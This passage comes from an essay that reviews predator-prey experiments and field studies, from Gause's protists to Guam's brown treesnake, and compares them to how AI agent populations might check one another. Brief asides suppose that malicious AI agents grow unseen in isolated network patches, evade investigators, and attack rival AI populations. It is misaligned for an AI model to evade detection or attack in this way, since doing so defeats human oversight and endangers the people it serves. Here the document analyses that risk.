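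*P. caudatum* did coexist with one relative, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure on these experiments, *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast. Diet may not be the whole explanation, since *Ingredients for protist coexistence* notes that *P. bursaria* has green algae living inside it and may release chemicals that harm its competitors. Still, the result fits the theory, because *P. caudatum* could not coexist with *P. aurelia*, which ate the same food.

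### Predators that ate all their prey

Gause's predator was *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled hunter that needs a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours. He put five *P. caudatum* into half a cubic centimeter of oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The predators multiplied, ate every *Paramecium* and then died. He repeated the experiment many times, adding the predators at different stages of the prey's growth and sometimes using a vessel with hundreds of thousands of organisms. He got the same result every time, so chance in a small population cannot explain it.

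The original predator-prey equations rule this outcome out, but *Didinium* does not decline as quickly as they predict. When it runs out of food, it keeps dividing into smaller and smaller individuals, which can still hunt. Three *Didinium* placed in a medium without prey became about seven within a day. The predators were still increasing when the equations predicted they would be dying off, so the last few *Paramecium* had no chance to recover.

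### Refuges, immigration and barriers

Gause next used a broth that left oatmeal sediment at the bottom of the tube. *Paramecium* swims into the sediment whether or not predators are present, and *Didinium* cannot catch it there. Of 30 tubes he examined after two days, 4 had lost all their prey and 26 still held both species, with 2 to 38 prey each. Of 25 tubes he examined after six days, 8 contained only prey, because the predators had starved. Tubes that started out alike now had different outcomes, so he could give only the probability of each outcome for any one tube.

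A refuge sustains the predators only if the prey leave it often enough. In the 8 tubes where they did not, the prey survived in the refuge and the predators died out, leaving the prey unchecked.

In dishes without sediment, Gause could keep both species going by adding one *Paramecium* and one *Didinium* every third day. A *Paramecium* that arrived in an empty dish multiplied. A *Didinium* that arrived later found plenty to eat, its descendants ate all the *Paramecium* and starved, and the next arrivals started the cycle again. Gause concluded that outside interference produced the cycles and that predation alone would not have produced them.

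Gause soon found a partial exception. In *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals* (1935), he fed *Paramecium* on yeast and obtained repeated cycles much like those in the equations. But he controlled the yeast's growth himself. Once a day, he doubled whatever the *Paramecium* had left or increased it by half. The experiment showed that the populations cycle when someone makes the prey grow as the equations assume. It left open whether they would cycle without that intervention.

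In *Experimental studies on predation* (1958), the California entomologist Carl Huffaker tried to make a predator and its prey persist together by changing the layout of their habitat. The prey was a mite that feeds on oranges, and the predator was another mite that eats the first. Huffaker arranged oranges on trays, sometimes close together and sometimes scattered among rubber balls, which gave the prey nothing to eat. In the simpler layouts, the predators found nearly all the prey and then starved, so the populations rose and fell only once. Spreading the oranges out was not enough to prevent this. The populations went through three cycles only in a much more elaborate layout, where petroleum jelly obstructed mites walking between oranges and small wooden posts let the prey launch themselves on silk threads.

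The barriers worked because they slowed the predators more than the prey. Prey that drifted to an empty orange had time to multiply and spread to other oranges before any predator arrived. Both species kept dying out on individual oranges, but never on all of them at once, so both persisted across the whole set. If the predators had crossed as easily as the prey, the trays would have been much like one large test tube.

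Gause had already mentioned a similar case in nature. Scale insects in New Mexico live in isolated patches on shrubs that cover thousands of square miles. Their enemies wipe out one colony after another, but the wind and the feet of birds carry young larvae to new shrubs. Firewalls and separate company systems might similarly divide AI agents into patches. This could preserve a variety of agents, but it could also give a malicious population time to grow in one patch before anyone found it.

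### More than fifty cycles in a flask

By the end of the century, many ecologists had reason to suspect that self-sustaining cycles exist only in theory. In one experiment, weevils and the parasites of their larvae went through about 20 cycles, but the oscillations stopped before the experiment ended. Most other closed systems lost a species or settled at constant numbers much sooner.

The strongest evidence to the contrary comes from Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*. They kept rotifers, which are microscopic freshwater animals, with the single-celled green algae they eat in a 0.8-liter chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow at a steady rate while an equal volume of the mixture flows out. Each day, 55% of the vessel's volume flowed through it. Light and temperature stayed constant, and nobody added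 organisms after the start. The supply of nitrate limited the algae, which gave them a carrying capacity.

In the longest run, which lasted over a year, the two populations completed more than 50 cycles, or about 300 rotifer generations, with no refuge, barriers or immigration to help them persist. Four more runs with the same two species and two with a different alga also produced long-lasting cycles. Each cycle took 6.7 days on average, and the rotifers usually peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the algae, which matches theory.

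The regular pattern sometimes broke down. In the longest run, rotifer numbers followed algae numbers regularly from day 100 to day 131. For the next 30 days both populations kept rising and falling, but without any fixed relation to each other, and then the old pattern returned without intervention. Across the five runs with the same species, regular cycles took up 66% of the time. Regular spells typically lasted 58 days and irregular ones 23 days. When Blasius and colleagues shuffled the measurements at random to see how much of this could be chance, the shuffled data also contained some apparently regular spells, but these typically lasted only 15 days.

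The populations in this system persisted but never settled at a stable equilibrium. Their cycle tended to re-establish itself after a lapse, unlike the cycles in the original equations.

Random disturbances may explain the lapses. When Blasius and colleagues added random variation in growth rates to a model of the flask, the model lost and regained its rhythm much as the real populations did. Two runs in which they varied the nutrient supply on an eight-day schedule had no such lapses. But in *New Publication in Nature*, a personal account of the project, Blasius still calls the origin of the shifts "mysterious". Bengfort, van Velzen and Gaedke (2017) had pointed out that neither the classic models nor models with prey evolution alone predict such interruptions.

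According to the same account, the first cultures fluctuated irregularly, and the team changed the algae, the conditions and the instruments before it saw steady cycles. Many runs ended in technical failure or bacterial contamination. The published data leave out runs cut short by leaks or power failures. That is reasonable for testing whether long persistence is possible at all, but the data cannot show how often a predator and prey chosen at random would persist. In a separate run, the cycles died out after the team raised the flow rate from 0.55 to 1.2 volumes a day. In the model, the rotifers go extinct at any rate above 0.87.

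Predator-prey cycles are easier to reproduce than to sustain for a year. Scheuerl and Stelzer (2019), in *Asexual reproduction changes predator population dynamics in a life predator–prey system*, ran 24 chemostats of rotifers and algae for 53 days, with four replicates of each combination of three nutrient levels and two types of rotifer. The populations cycled in all 24. Purely asexual rotifers had their widest swings, relative to their average numbers, at the lowest nutrient level. Rosenzweig's paradox of enrichment predicts the opposite, so this is another experiment that failed to show it.

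### Prey that evolve

Gause compared immune individuals in an epidemic to prey in a refuge, because the disease cannot infect them. If immunity is inherited, a population can in effect evolve its own refuge. In organisms that divide every day or so, this can happen within a single experiment.

Takehito Yoshida and others demonstrated the effect with rotifers and algae in experiments published from 2003 onward. *Challenges for Complex Microbial Ecosystems* (Haruta, Yoshida and colleagues, 2013) reviews these experiments. When all the algae belonged to one clone, and so had almost no inherited differences, the populations cycled every 7 to 10 days, with the rotifers a quarter of a cycle behind the algae. When there were several clones, a cycle took 30 to 60 days, and rotifers were most numerous when algae were scarcest.

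Some clones had defended cells that could pass through a rotifer's gut alive, but these clones grew more slowly when nutrients were short. While rotifers were abundant, the defended algae increased, and the rotifers then declined for lack of food they could digest. With few rotifers left, the undefended algae outgrew the defended ones and the food supply recovered. Each cycle took longer because the defended algae had to replace the undefended ones, and then be replaced by them, before the next cycle could start.

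Evolution can even hide the predation. *Cryptic Population Dynamics* (Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues, 2007) describes two runs in which the number of rotifers rose and fell widely while the total number of algae hardly changed. One run began with three ordinary short cycles. Then, sometime between days 45 and 55, the algae dropped to a low, constant level, although the rotifers kept cycling about every 16 days. Anyone who saw only the two totals would have concluded that the rotifers were eating something else.

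A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose there are x₁ defended and x₂ undefended prey, and that p₁ and p₂ measure how easily a predator can consume each type. The total number of prey is x₁ + x₂, but the food available to predators is

Q = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂

Let p₁ be 0.1 and p₂ be 1. With 50 prey of each type, Q is 55. With 90 defended and 10 undefended, Q is only 19. The predators' food has fallen by almost two-thirds, though the total number of prey is still 100. In Yoshida and colleagues' model, this happens when the defense works well and has only a small drawback for the prey, provided that the predators and undefended prey would have cycled on their own.

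They had not measured the proportions of the algal clones in those two runs, so this explanation was an inference for the algae. Direct evidence came from bacteria and a virus that kills them. In two cultures, researchers added a resistant strain of bacteria about 75 hours after the start, with a genetic marker so they could count it. The total number of bacteria then stopped cycling, but the number of viruses kept cycling, and in one culture it ranged over five orders of magnitude. In two other cultures, resistance arose by mutation, with the same result.

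Counting the AI agents on a network may not show whether a competitive check is working. If the number stayed constant, investigators could be having no effect, or agents that evade them could be steadily replacing agents that don't. In a simulation by Yoshida and colleagues, a small permanent increase in the number of predators was enough for defended prey to eliminate the undefended type.

### When evolution saves the predator, and when it stops the cycle

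If prey lose their defenses while predators are rare, the prey's evolution may also rescue a predator that is about to die out. Hermann and Becks (2022), in *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction*, tested this by adding salt to flasks of rotifers and the algae they eat. The salt killed rotifers but had no significant effect on the algae. They used three concentrations of salt and seven starting mixtures of a defended and an undefended algal clone, from entirely undefended to entirely defended, with ten replicates of each combination, for a total of 210 flasks.

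At the lowest concentration of salt, the rotifers died out in only one flask. At the highest, they declined in every flask, and fewer than half the populations survived in each mixture. The starting mixture mattered most at the middle concentration. Only one rotifer population survived there when at least 90% of the algae were defended, and none survived when all were. When 70% were defended, rotifer numbers often fell, then recovered after the undefended algae had multiplied. When too few algae were undefended at the start, the rotifers died out before their food recovered.

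The experiment lasted eight days, or about four rotifer generations, which is long enough to see a rescue but far too short to show persistence. The rescue also depended on the undefended type still being present, and on defense slowing growth enough that the undefended type grew faster when rotifers were scarce. These conditions might not hold for software. An AI agent that could avoid detection without any disadvantage to itself would have no reason to stop when investigators became rare.

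In another experiment, new defenses ended large swings. De la Cruz Barron, van Velzen and colleagues (2023), in *Shifts from cooperative to individual-based predation defense determine microbial predator-prey dynamics*, kept bacteria with flagellates, single-celled predators that swim with whip-like tails. They followed 16 cultures for five weeks, about 35 predator generations, and replaced half of each culture with fresh medium every day. They grew each culture's bacteria from a single colony to rule out inherited differences at the start.

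All 16 cultures went through the same stages. For about eight days, the flagellates kept the bacteria down. Then the bacteria began releasing a substance that stopped the flagellates from growing, and the flagellates nearly disappeared. They recovered after day 16, and around day 20 mutant bacteria appeared that grew into filaments, most of them too long for a flagellate to eat. The populations then approached a steady state. The averages below are per milliliter, with each micrometer of filament counted as one cell.

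| | Days 13–16, toxin defense | After day 30, filaments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagellates | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| Single-celled bacteria | 70 million | 5 million |
| Filamentous bacteria | 0 | 20 million |
| Bacteria per flagellate | 35,000 | 313 |

The toxin protected the bacterial population far better than the filaments did, and the flagellates never became resistant to it, even after more than 50 days. Toxin production still lost out to filaments because the toxin benefited every bacterium in the flask, including those that did not produce it, while a filament protected only itself. In the model that de la Cruz Barron and colleagues fitted to the data, bacteria also stop producing toxin once flagellates are rare, so the flagellates come back and the filaments get a chance to spread. People who relaxed their monitoring of AI agents after a quiet year would be taking a similar risk.

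The predators survived among mostly inedible prey because the filaments kept shedding single cells that the predators could eat. The numbers were steady only from about the fourth week to the end of the experiment, which is a short time for judging stability. But the cultures had started with flagellate densities that differed a hundredfold, and after the sixth day this made no difference to their course. This is good evidence that the steady state did not arise by chance.

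### From flasks to open systems

Gause expected people to object that they could learn nothing useful from two species "snatched" from a natural community and put in a tube. He replied that he could recover the cycles by adding complications one at a time. The advantage of a flask is this control. An experimenter can remove every refuge or reduce the algae to a single clone and see what changes, which nobody can do in a lake.

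A laboratory experiment can also show whether something is possible. Blasius and colleagues recorded one run of 50 cycles, which is enough to refute the previously reasonable view that long-lasting cycles always need outside help. But one run is little evidence of what usually happens. Haruta and colleagues review some of the clearest cases of evolution altering population cycles, yet even they say that ecologists are far from being able to conclude that this feedback is universally important in wild systems.

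Most of these experiments had one predator and one kind of prey. In the wild, a predator may survive a shortage by eating something else, and so keep killing the scarce prey when the simple equations predict it would starve. Prey may also have several enemies, and a defense against one may leave them exposed to another. The predators in these experiments also had little chance to evolve, because most of the experiments were short and the virus in the bacterial cultures belonged to a type that does not evolve to overcome resistance. Yoshida and colleagues note that ordinary cycles might return if a predator overcame the prey's defense.

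Conditions in a chemostat are also unusually regular. Food arrives at a constant rate, and the outflow removes the same fraction of every population each day, however large the population is or however well it defends itself. The experimenter sets this limit and no organism in the flask can evade it, whereas AI agents on the internet face no equivalent limit.

Opening a system to immigration also does not always make its checks more secure. Immigration restarted both populations in Gause's dishes. This helps if the goal is for predators and prey to persist, but it also means that clearing the dish is never enough to eliminate the prey, because a single new arrival can start the cycle again.

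## Predators and prey in the wild

Some of the longest records of wild predators and prey come from the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs across Canada from the 1670s onward and noted how many pelts came in from each trading post. In the 1920s the English zoologist Charles Elton realized that these records contradicted a common belief of the time, that animal numbers stay steady when people leave them alone.

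### Lynx and hares

In western Canada, the number of lynx pelts rose and fell between 1821 and 1910, peaking every 9.6 years on average. Lynx in the northern forest live mainly on snowshoe hares, whose numbers follow a cycle of the same length. The lynx usually peak a year or two after the hares. The pattern looks so much like the cycles in Lotka and Volterra's equations that textbooks have long used it as their example.

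Fur returns can't show that lynx cause the cycle, though. They count animals that people trapped and sold, and trapping varies from year to year. In 1831 a company manager in northern Ontario reported that the local Ojibway were starving for lack of "rabbits" (actually hares) and had to spend all their time fishing instead of trapping. So a shortage of hares could lower the count of lynx pelts even if the lynx were doing well. In 1973 the ecologist Michael Gilpin pointed out that the lynx peak before the hares in part of the record, which, taken literally, would mean that the hares were eating the lynx.

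Even a perfect count of hares and lynx would not show what causes their cycles. The two curves would look much the same if a shortage of twigs drove the hare cycle and lynx bred well whenever hares were plentiful. Hares cycle even on Anticosti Island in eastern Canada, which has no lynx.

### The Kluane experiment

Charles Krebs and his colleagues, who began work near Kluane Lake in the Yukon in 1976, tested the possible causes of the snowshoe hare cycle by changing them. During the cycle of 1986 to 1996, they enclosed a square kilometer of forest with a two-meter electric fence that kept out lynx and coyotes but let hares through. They spread rabbit chow all year on other plots, one of which they also fenced. They also fertilized two areas to see whether better plant growth would produce more hares. *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle* (Krebs, Boutin and colleagues,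 1995) reported the results for the peak and decline of the cycle.

| Treatment | Hare density, compared with untreated forest |
|---|---|
| Fertilizer | No increase |
| Fence against mammals | 2 times |
| Extra food | 3 times |
| Fence and extra food | 11 times |

If the effects of the fence and the food had simply multiplied, hare density in the plot with both would have been six times normal. Krebs and his colleagues concluded that the cycle comes from an interaction among plants, hares and predators, which a two-population model leaves out.

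Food alone did not prevent the crash. Much of the increase on the fed plots came from hares moving in, and the fed hares then declined along with the rest. In an earlier cycle, the team had provided natural food by cutting down spruce and aspen trees through three winters, which made no difference to the decline either. Predators killed about 95% of the radio-collared adult hares, while only about 3% starved. The predators included coyotes, goshawks and great horned owls as well as lynx. When several predators eat the same prey, the others can make up for the loss of one, which helps explain what happened on Anticosti Island.

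Predators also reduced the number of hares born. *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle* (Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin, 2018) attributes the fall in births to chronic stress from being chased, an effect that a count of kills would not include.

The experiment's main weakness is that the team could afford only one fence of each kind, so some unknown difference between the plots might account for part of the result. The fences also didn't keep out birds of prey, and many collared hares died after wandering outside, which probably made predation look less important than it was. It is also unclear why extra food helped so much inside the fence, when the team found no sign that hares elsewhere were short of food in winter. The figure of 11 is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that predators drive the decline is strong.

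Predators at Kluane clearly limit the hares, but so late that the hares multiply largely unhindered for several years of each cycle. A check that late would be of little use against AI agents that could do serious harm while numerous.

### How common cycles are

The lynx and hare cycles are famous partly because they are so regular. Kendall, Prendergast and Bjørnstad (1998), in *The macroecology of population dynamics*, looked for cycles in 694 records of animal populations in the Northern Hemisphere, each at least 25 years long. They called a population cyclic if random noise would produce a rhythm that strong less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 29% of the populations were cyclic. The share was 43% for fish, 33% for mammals, 16% for insects and 13% for birds.

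Most of the mammals were North American carnivores with valuable fur, and most of the fish came from commercial fisheries, so the sample is not typical of animals in general, and hunting and fishing may have produced some of the cycles. Kendall and his coauthors considered the birds their most representative group. After subtracting the 5% that chance would produce, they estimated that 3% to 15% of the bird populations had real cycles. The results also depended on the length of the record. When they used only the first 24 years of each series, 6% of the bird populations passed the test, barely more than chance would produce.

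The survey's test might also count some populations as cyclic when they only drift. It compares each record with noise in which one year's number has no effect on the next, but a real population that is large this year will probably be fairly large next year too. As a result, slow, random drift can look like a long cycle. The survey removed long-term trends first, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

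A population without a cycle may still fluctuate irregularly. Finding a cycle also doesn't identify its cause, as the fur returns show. The survey is good evidence that regular cycles are fairly common but far from universal. It doesn't show how often predators keep their prey in check.

### Wolves and moose on Isle Royale

Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, matches the two-species equations about as closely as a wild place can. Its wolves eat mainly moose, and the moose have no other predator. Researchers have counted both since 1958, in the longest continuous predator-prey study in the world.

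For the first few years, the numbers of wolves and moose on Isle Royale changed little, and ecologists concluded that the island had some kind of natural balance. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *An Overview of the Study* describes the later changes that contradicted this conclusion. The moose population had doubled by 1969. There were 50 wolves by 1980 but only 14 two years later, largely because people had accidentally brought in canine parvovirus, a dog disease. The wolf population then stayed in the low teens for much of a decade, even though the wolves had plenty to eat.

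With so few wolves, the moose increased to almost 2,400 by 1996. Then the worst winter in more than a century, an outbreak of ticks and a shortage of food reduced them to about 500. In 1997 a single male wolf crossed the ice from Canada, and his descendants did well for some years. By 2006 there were 30 wolves, but moose were becoming scarce, and one pack after another failed. Only two wolves remained in 2016.

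Inbreeding probably caused much of the decline, since the population had descended from one female and two males. As Michigan Tech's *Genomics of Isle Royale Wolves Reveal Impacts of Inbreeding* (2019) explains, animals with closely related parents often inherit two identical copies of a gene, which allows harmful recessive traits to appear. The predator-prey equations don't account for this. They predict that a rare predator population will recover as soon as prey are abundant, but the wolves kept dwindling despite abundant prey.

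The National Park Service brought 19 new wolves to Isle Royale in 2018 and 2019. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reports an estimated 37 wolves, the most since the late 1970s, and 524 moose, down from about 2,000 in 2019. Wolves had killed about 24% of the moose in the past year, and for the first time in 68 years, the survey team saw no calves. The university attributes the decline to wolves, but its *Isle Royale Winter Study* (2023) reported that one to three moose starved for every one that wolves killed. Hunger seems to have caused much of the early decline, and wolves have become more important since.

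The long record also lets researchers test how closely the two populations are linked. According to the Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *The Population Biology of Isle Royale Wolves and Moose*, the number of moose per wolf explains about half of the variation in how many moose each wolf kills, but wolves' food supply explains only about a fifth of the variation in how fast their population grows. Wolf numbers therefore respond only weakly to food, and disease, inbreeding and luck account for much of the remaining variation.

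Predation on the island also tends to destabilize the moose population. Suppose 20 wolves kill 100 moose a year. That is 5% of the population when there are 2,000 moose, but 20% when there are 500. Wolves kill fewer moose when moose are scarce, but not few enough to cancel this effect. So wolves have the least influence when moose are most numerous, and they make declines worse. Across most densities in the record, moose numbers tend to grow faster when there are more moose, which is an Allee effect. Crowding clearly reverses this only at the very highest density.

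The Project does not expect wolves to eliminate the moose, because the wolves would probably starve first. Mongabay's *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study says* (2026) summarizes a study that estimated the wolves have more than an 80% chance of lasting 20 years. That leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of losing them. Since the study ended, the wolves have increased and the moose have declined sharply.

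### What happens when predators disappear

If predators limit their prey, then removing them should allow the prey to multiply. Some of the best evidence comes from sea otters in the North Pacific. Hunters had nearly wiped them out by the early 1900s, and they later returned to some of Alaska's Aleutian Islands but not to others. In 1974 James Estes and John Palmisano compared the two kinds of island. Kelp forests grew offshore at the islands with otters, which eat sea urchins, while at the islands without otters, urchins covered the seabed and had eaten most of the kelp.

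Islands can differ in other ways, but when the otters declined again in the 1990s, Estes and others followed the change at a single island, Adak. Over about ten years, the total weight of urchins there increased roughly eightfold, and the kelp thinned to about a twelfth of its former density. This is what one would expect if otters had been limiting the urchins.

Killer whales, which had begun to eat otters, probably caused the decline. Estes and his colleagues calculated that fewer than four whales eating only otters could have killed about 40,000 of them in six years. So a few animals from outside the coastal ecosystem may have ended the otters' control over urchins along a long stretch of coast by changing their diet.

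Something similar happened on land after a dam in Venezuela created Lago Guri, a lake that turned hilltops into islands. The smallest islands couldn't support jaguars or other large predators. In 2001 John Terborgh and others reported that rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leaf-cutter ants on the predator-free islands were 10 to 100 times as dense as on the nearby mainland. They were eating so many seedlings and saplings that few young trees survived. Some of this crowding may have occurred because the animals couldn't leave, but isolation alone would not explain such large differences very well, particularly in animals as different as monkeys and ants.

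Ecologists call such an effect a trophic cascade, in which predators affect plants indirectly, through the animals that eat the plants. The plants benefit greatly when predators eat those animals. Humans who hoped that AIs would protect them by restraining one another would be in roughly the position of the kelp, which benefits from otters but can't influence whether they stay.

### The dispute over Yellowstone

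Yellowstone National Park is a test of the reverse case, in which people bring a predator back. By the 1920s people had exterminated the park's wolves and greatly reduced its cougars, and elk then ate back the willows and aspens for decades. Wolves returned in 1995 and 1996. Mountain Journal's *Have Wolves Saved Aspen Trees in Yellowstone National Park* reports that the northern elk herd fell from 17,000 in 1995 to under 2,000 by 2012. Ecologists disagree sharply about how far the wolves restored the park, although the popular story credits them with restoring it.

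Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, argue for a large effect. They used measurements of streamside willows, whose average height rose from 92 centimeters in 2001 to 192 in 2020. From the heights, they estimated that the willows' average crown volume, the space a plant's branches and leaves occupy, had increased by about 1,500%. They judged this stronger than most trophic cascades that other researchers had measured around the world.

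The large percentage comes mainly from converting height to volume. The formula makes volume proportional to height raised to the power 3.25, so a plant that doubles in height has about 9.5 times the volume. Averaging raises the figure further, because a few tall plants contribute most of the total. The same measurements therefore show both a doubling in height and a sixteenfold increase in volume.

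MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, call this circular. That seems a little harsh, since foresters routinely estimate tree volume from simpler measurements. But such an estimate works only if the plants have the assumed shape, and the formula's developers had warned against applying it to heavily browsed willows. The sample is a more serious problem. Only three of the 22 plots measured in 2020 had measurements from 2001, so the average compares largely different plants. MacNulty and his coauthors add that people hunted many of the elk when the animals left the park, so it is wrong to credit the decline to wolves and other carnivores alone.

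They place more weight on a long field experiment, published by Hobbs and others in 2024, that varied both browsing and water supply and found a relatively weak cascade. Elk and bison were still eating the willows, which also lacked groundwater because many streams had cut deep channels after the beavers disappeared. Ripple and colleagues can point to one of the project's fenced sites, where willows outside the fence averaged 165 centimeters in 2020 and those inside were only 18% taller. This suggests that browsing there had become light, but it is one site, and willow recovery varies greatly from place to place.

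Researchers also disagree about aspens. A July 2025 study found more than ten times as many young aspens over six feet tall in 2021 as in 1998. In 2026, according to ScienceAlert, MacNulty and others replied that the study had substantially overstated the cascade's strength. An earlier analysis, described by The Wildlife Society, had found that researchers exaggerated aspen recovery when they did not choose their trees at random. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reintroduced Wolves Are Helping Baby Aspen Trees Flourish in Northern Yellowstone* notes that grizzly bears also killed elk, and that bison have flourished as elk declined. Bison are harder for wolves to kill, so they may be taking over some of the browsing.

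The critics have the stronger argument about the size of the effect, mainly because Hobbs and others ran an experiment. There is less disagreement about what happened while the wolves were absent. Ripple and colleagues regard the effects of removing wolves as relatively settled, and they too accept that the park has not simply returned to its earlier condition. Removing a predator can cause changes, such as the loss of beavers and a lower water table, that remain after the predator comes back. Isle Royale has a milder version of this problem. Its young balsam firs grew only 2.7 centimeters last year, compared with about 20 in years of light browsing, even though most of the moose that ate them are gone.

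### The "balance of nature" and the communities that lasted

The National Wildlife Federation's *Watching Wolves On a Wild Ride* reports that in the early years on Isle Royale, conservationists presented the findings as examples of nature in harmony, with wolves protecting the forest by culling weak moose. They were partly right, since the experiments and removals described above show that predators often limit their prey and sometimes protect plants by doing so.

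But that compares prey numbers with and without predators. It does not imply that the numbers are steady or return to some natural level after a disturbance. At Kluane, predators keep hares well below the density they could otherwise reach, and the hares still crash about every ten years. On Isle Royale, wolves strongly affect the moose population and help make it less stable.

People may believe in a balance because most of the communities they see have existed for a long time. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. If wolves and moose reached 1,000 similar islands, and each year 5% of the islands that still had both lost one of them, about 46 islands would have both after 60 years. A visitor who saw only those islands might well conclude that wolves and moose balance each other, even though each island would still have a 5% chance of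 losing one of the species in the following year.

Real islands differ, which makes survival more informative. Suppose that half the islands have rugged country where moose can escape, and a yearly risk of only 1%, while the other half have a risk of 10%. After 60 years, about 274 of the first kind would still have both species, and probably one of the second. Nearly all the survivors would have rugged country, so ecologists could learn a lot about stability by studying them. Some of the "devious strategies" that May told ecologists to look for may have become common in this way, because communities without them collapsed. But a newly stocked island would be as likely to have the 10% risk as the 1% risk, so the survivors' record would be a poor guide to its prospects.

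Without human help, Isle Royale's wolves would probably have died out by now, and the island would have dropped out of the sample. They persisted because one wolf crossed the ice to the island and the Park Service later brought 19 more, much as new arrivals kept both species going in Gause's dishes.

Stephenson's comparison of AIs with wild species depends on a sample of this kind. The species alive today belong to communities that have survived a very long process of elimination, which AI agents have barely begun. Developers could speed up the process by running thousands of small trial systems and discarding those in which one population takes over, but the remaining systems would have been tested only under the trial conditions. When a species disappears from one island, other islands are usually unaffected, whereas AI agents that share the internet and a few suppliers of computing power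 are more like the inhabitants of a single island.

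## Invasive species and the failure of existing checks

People have introduced species to new islands, lakes and continents many thousands of times, mostly by accident. Species arrive through shipping, air travel, farming and pet ownership, and each arrival is an unplanned test of whether the species already there can restrain a newcomer. An introduced species that spreads and does harm is called invasive.

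### How many newcomers do harm

The broadest count of alien species comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 37,000 species that people brought to new regions and that established populations there, with about 200 more each year. Researchers have documented harm from just over 3,500 of them, a little under 10%.

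| Group | Invasive species | Share of established alien species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

Even the 10% figure overstates the danger of a typical introduction, because the 37,000 species are only those that survived. Accidental introductions that fail generally go unrecorded. The best records of failure are for insects that people released to control pests, and only about a third of those releases led to a lasting population. If accidental arrivals survived at the same rate, roughly 3% of introductions would end in documented harm. The survival rate is probably lower, since nobody picks accidental arrivals to suit the climate. But many of these species have had little study, and some alien species stay rare for decades before they spread, so the share of the 37,000 that eventually does harm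 may be more than 10%.

Most introductions fail or do little damage, but the exceptions have done a great deal. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%. Of the extinctions in which they were a major cause, 90% happened on islands. Roy and colleagues' figures also suggest that a small minority of species does the worst damage. At least 218 alien species, about one in 170 of those established, have wiped out a native species somewhere. People should therefore expect to see a long run of harmless newcomers even in a place where a disastrous one is possible.

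Harmful newcomers are also hard to identify in advance. In the Black Sea, the sea walnut, a comb jelly, ate most of the tiny animals that anchovies feed on and helped cause the anchovy population to collapse. It also lives in the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where no such collapse has followed.

### The brown treesnake on Guam

Twelve native bird species lived in the forests of Guam, a US island in the western Pacific. No snake hunted them until the brown treesnake arrived shortly after the Second World War, probably hidden in military cargo. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that ten or fewer snakes founded the population, possibly just one pregnant female. The snakes hunt at night and mostly in trees, so few people noticed them spreading across the island over the next two decades. When birds began to disappear, researchers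 first suspected disease or pesticides.

Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, identified the snake as the cause of the birds' decline. Its range had expanded as the birds' ranges shrank. That could have been a coincidence, so Savidge also set out traps baited with birds. Snakes took a great many of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild bird numbers were stable.

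According to Island Conservation (2026), an organization that removes invasive species from islands, the birds were lost because they had evolved without such snakes and had no defenses against them. Ecologists call this prey naivety. The explanation is plausible, though part of the evidence that the birds were defenseless is that they died out. Forest birds also breed far more slowly than the algae in Yoshida's flasks, and on Guam they had few places to hide while they adapted. Savidge found refuges only in towns, on concrete or metal structures, and in the savanna.

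In the original equations, the predators would have starved before eating the last birds. Naivety alone doesn't explain why the snakes didn't. Treesnakes also eat small lizards, which were abundant, and Savidge concluded that this diet kept the snakes numerous in the forest while they wiped out their more vulnerable prey.

As in the earlier equations, the birds decline if aP, their death rate from predation, exceeds their growth rate. Suppose the lizards alone can support 50 snakes per hectare, and each of those snakes adds 0.01 a year to the birds' death rate. Then aP is 0.5. If the birds' growth rate without snakes is 0.3, their numbers shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year and halve every three and a half years. A population of 1,000 birds falls to one in about 35 years. The number of snakes hardly changes, because birds were never a large part of their food. The birds would survive only if there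 were fewer than 30 snakes per hectare.

Ecologists call this apparent competition. More lizards mean fewer birds, as if the two competed for food, but they affect each other only through the snakes that eat both. An AI population that covered its running costs with income from ordinary customers could keep attacking a weak rival in the same way, because its income would not fall as the rival disappeared.

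Guam has lost ten of its 12 forest birds, including the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, according to Island Conservation (2025). The losses also removed checks on other species. *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* studied spiders across Guam's landscape after nearly all the birds that eat insects and spiders were gone, and found that the birds had been keeping spider numbers down. Trees may also suffer, because about 70% of the roughly 45 native tree species in the islands' limestone forest depend mainly on birds to spread their seeds, according to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*.

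Hunger was the first strong limit on the snakes. Cats, dogs and pigs kill a few of them, but almost all recorded deaths involved starvation or low body weight. In the early 1980s, about 30 years after the snakes arrived, they became thinner all over the island as most of their native prey disappeared. By the mid-1990s, their density had fallen to about half its peak and leveled off. The snakes now feed on rats, lizards and birds that were introduced before they arrived. University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) gives densities of up to 30,000 snakes per square mile in some areas, or about 116 per hectare. Large snakes elsewhere average about two per hectare.

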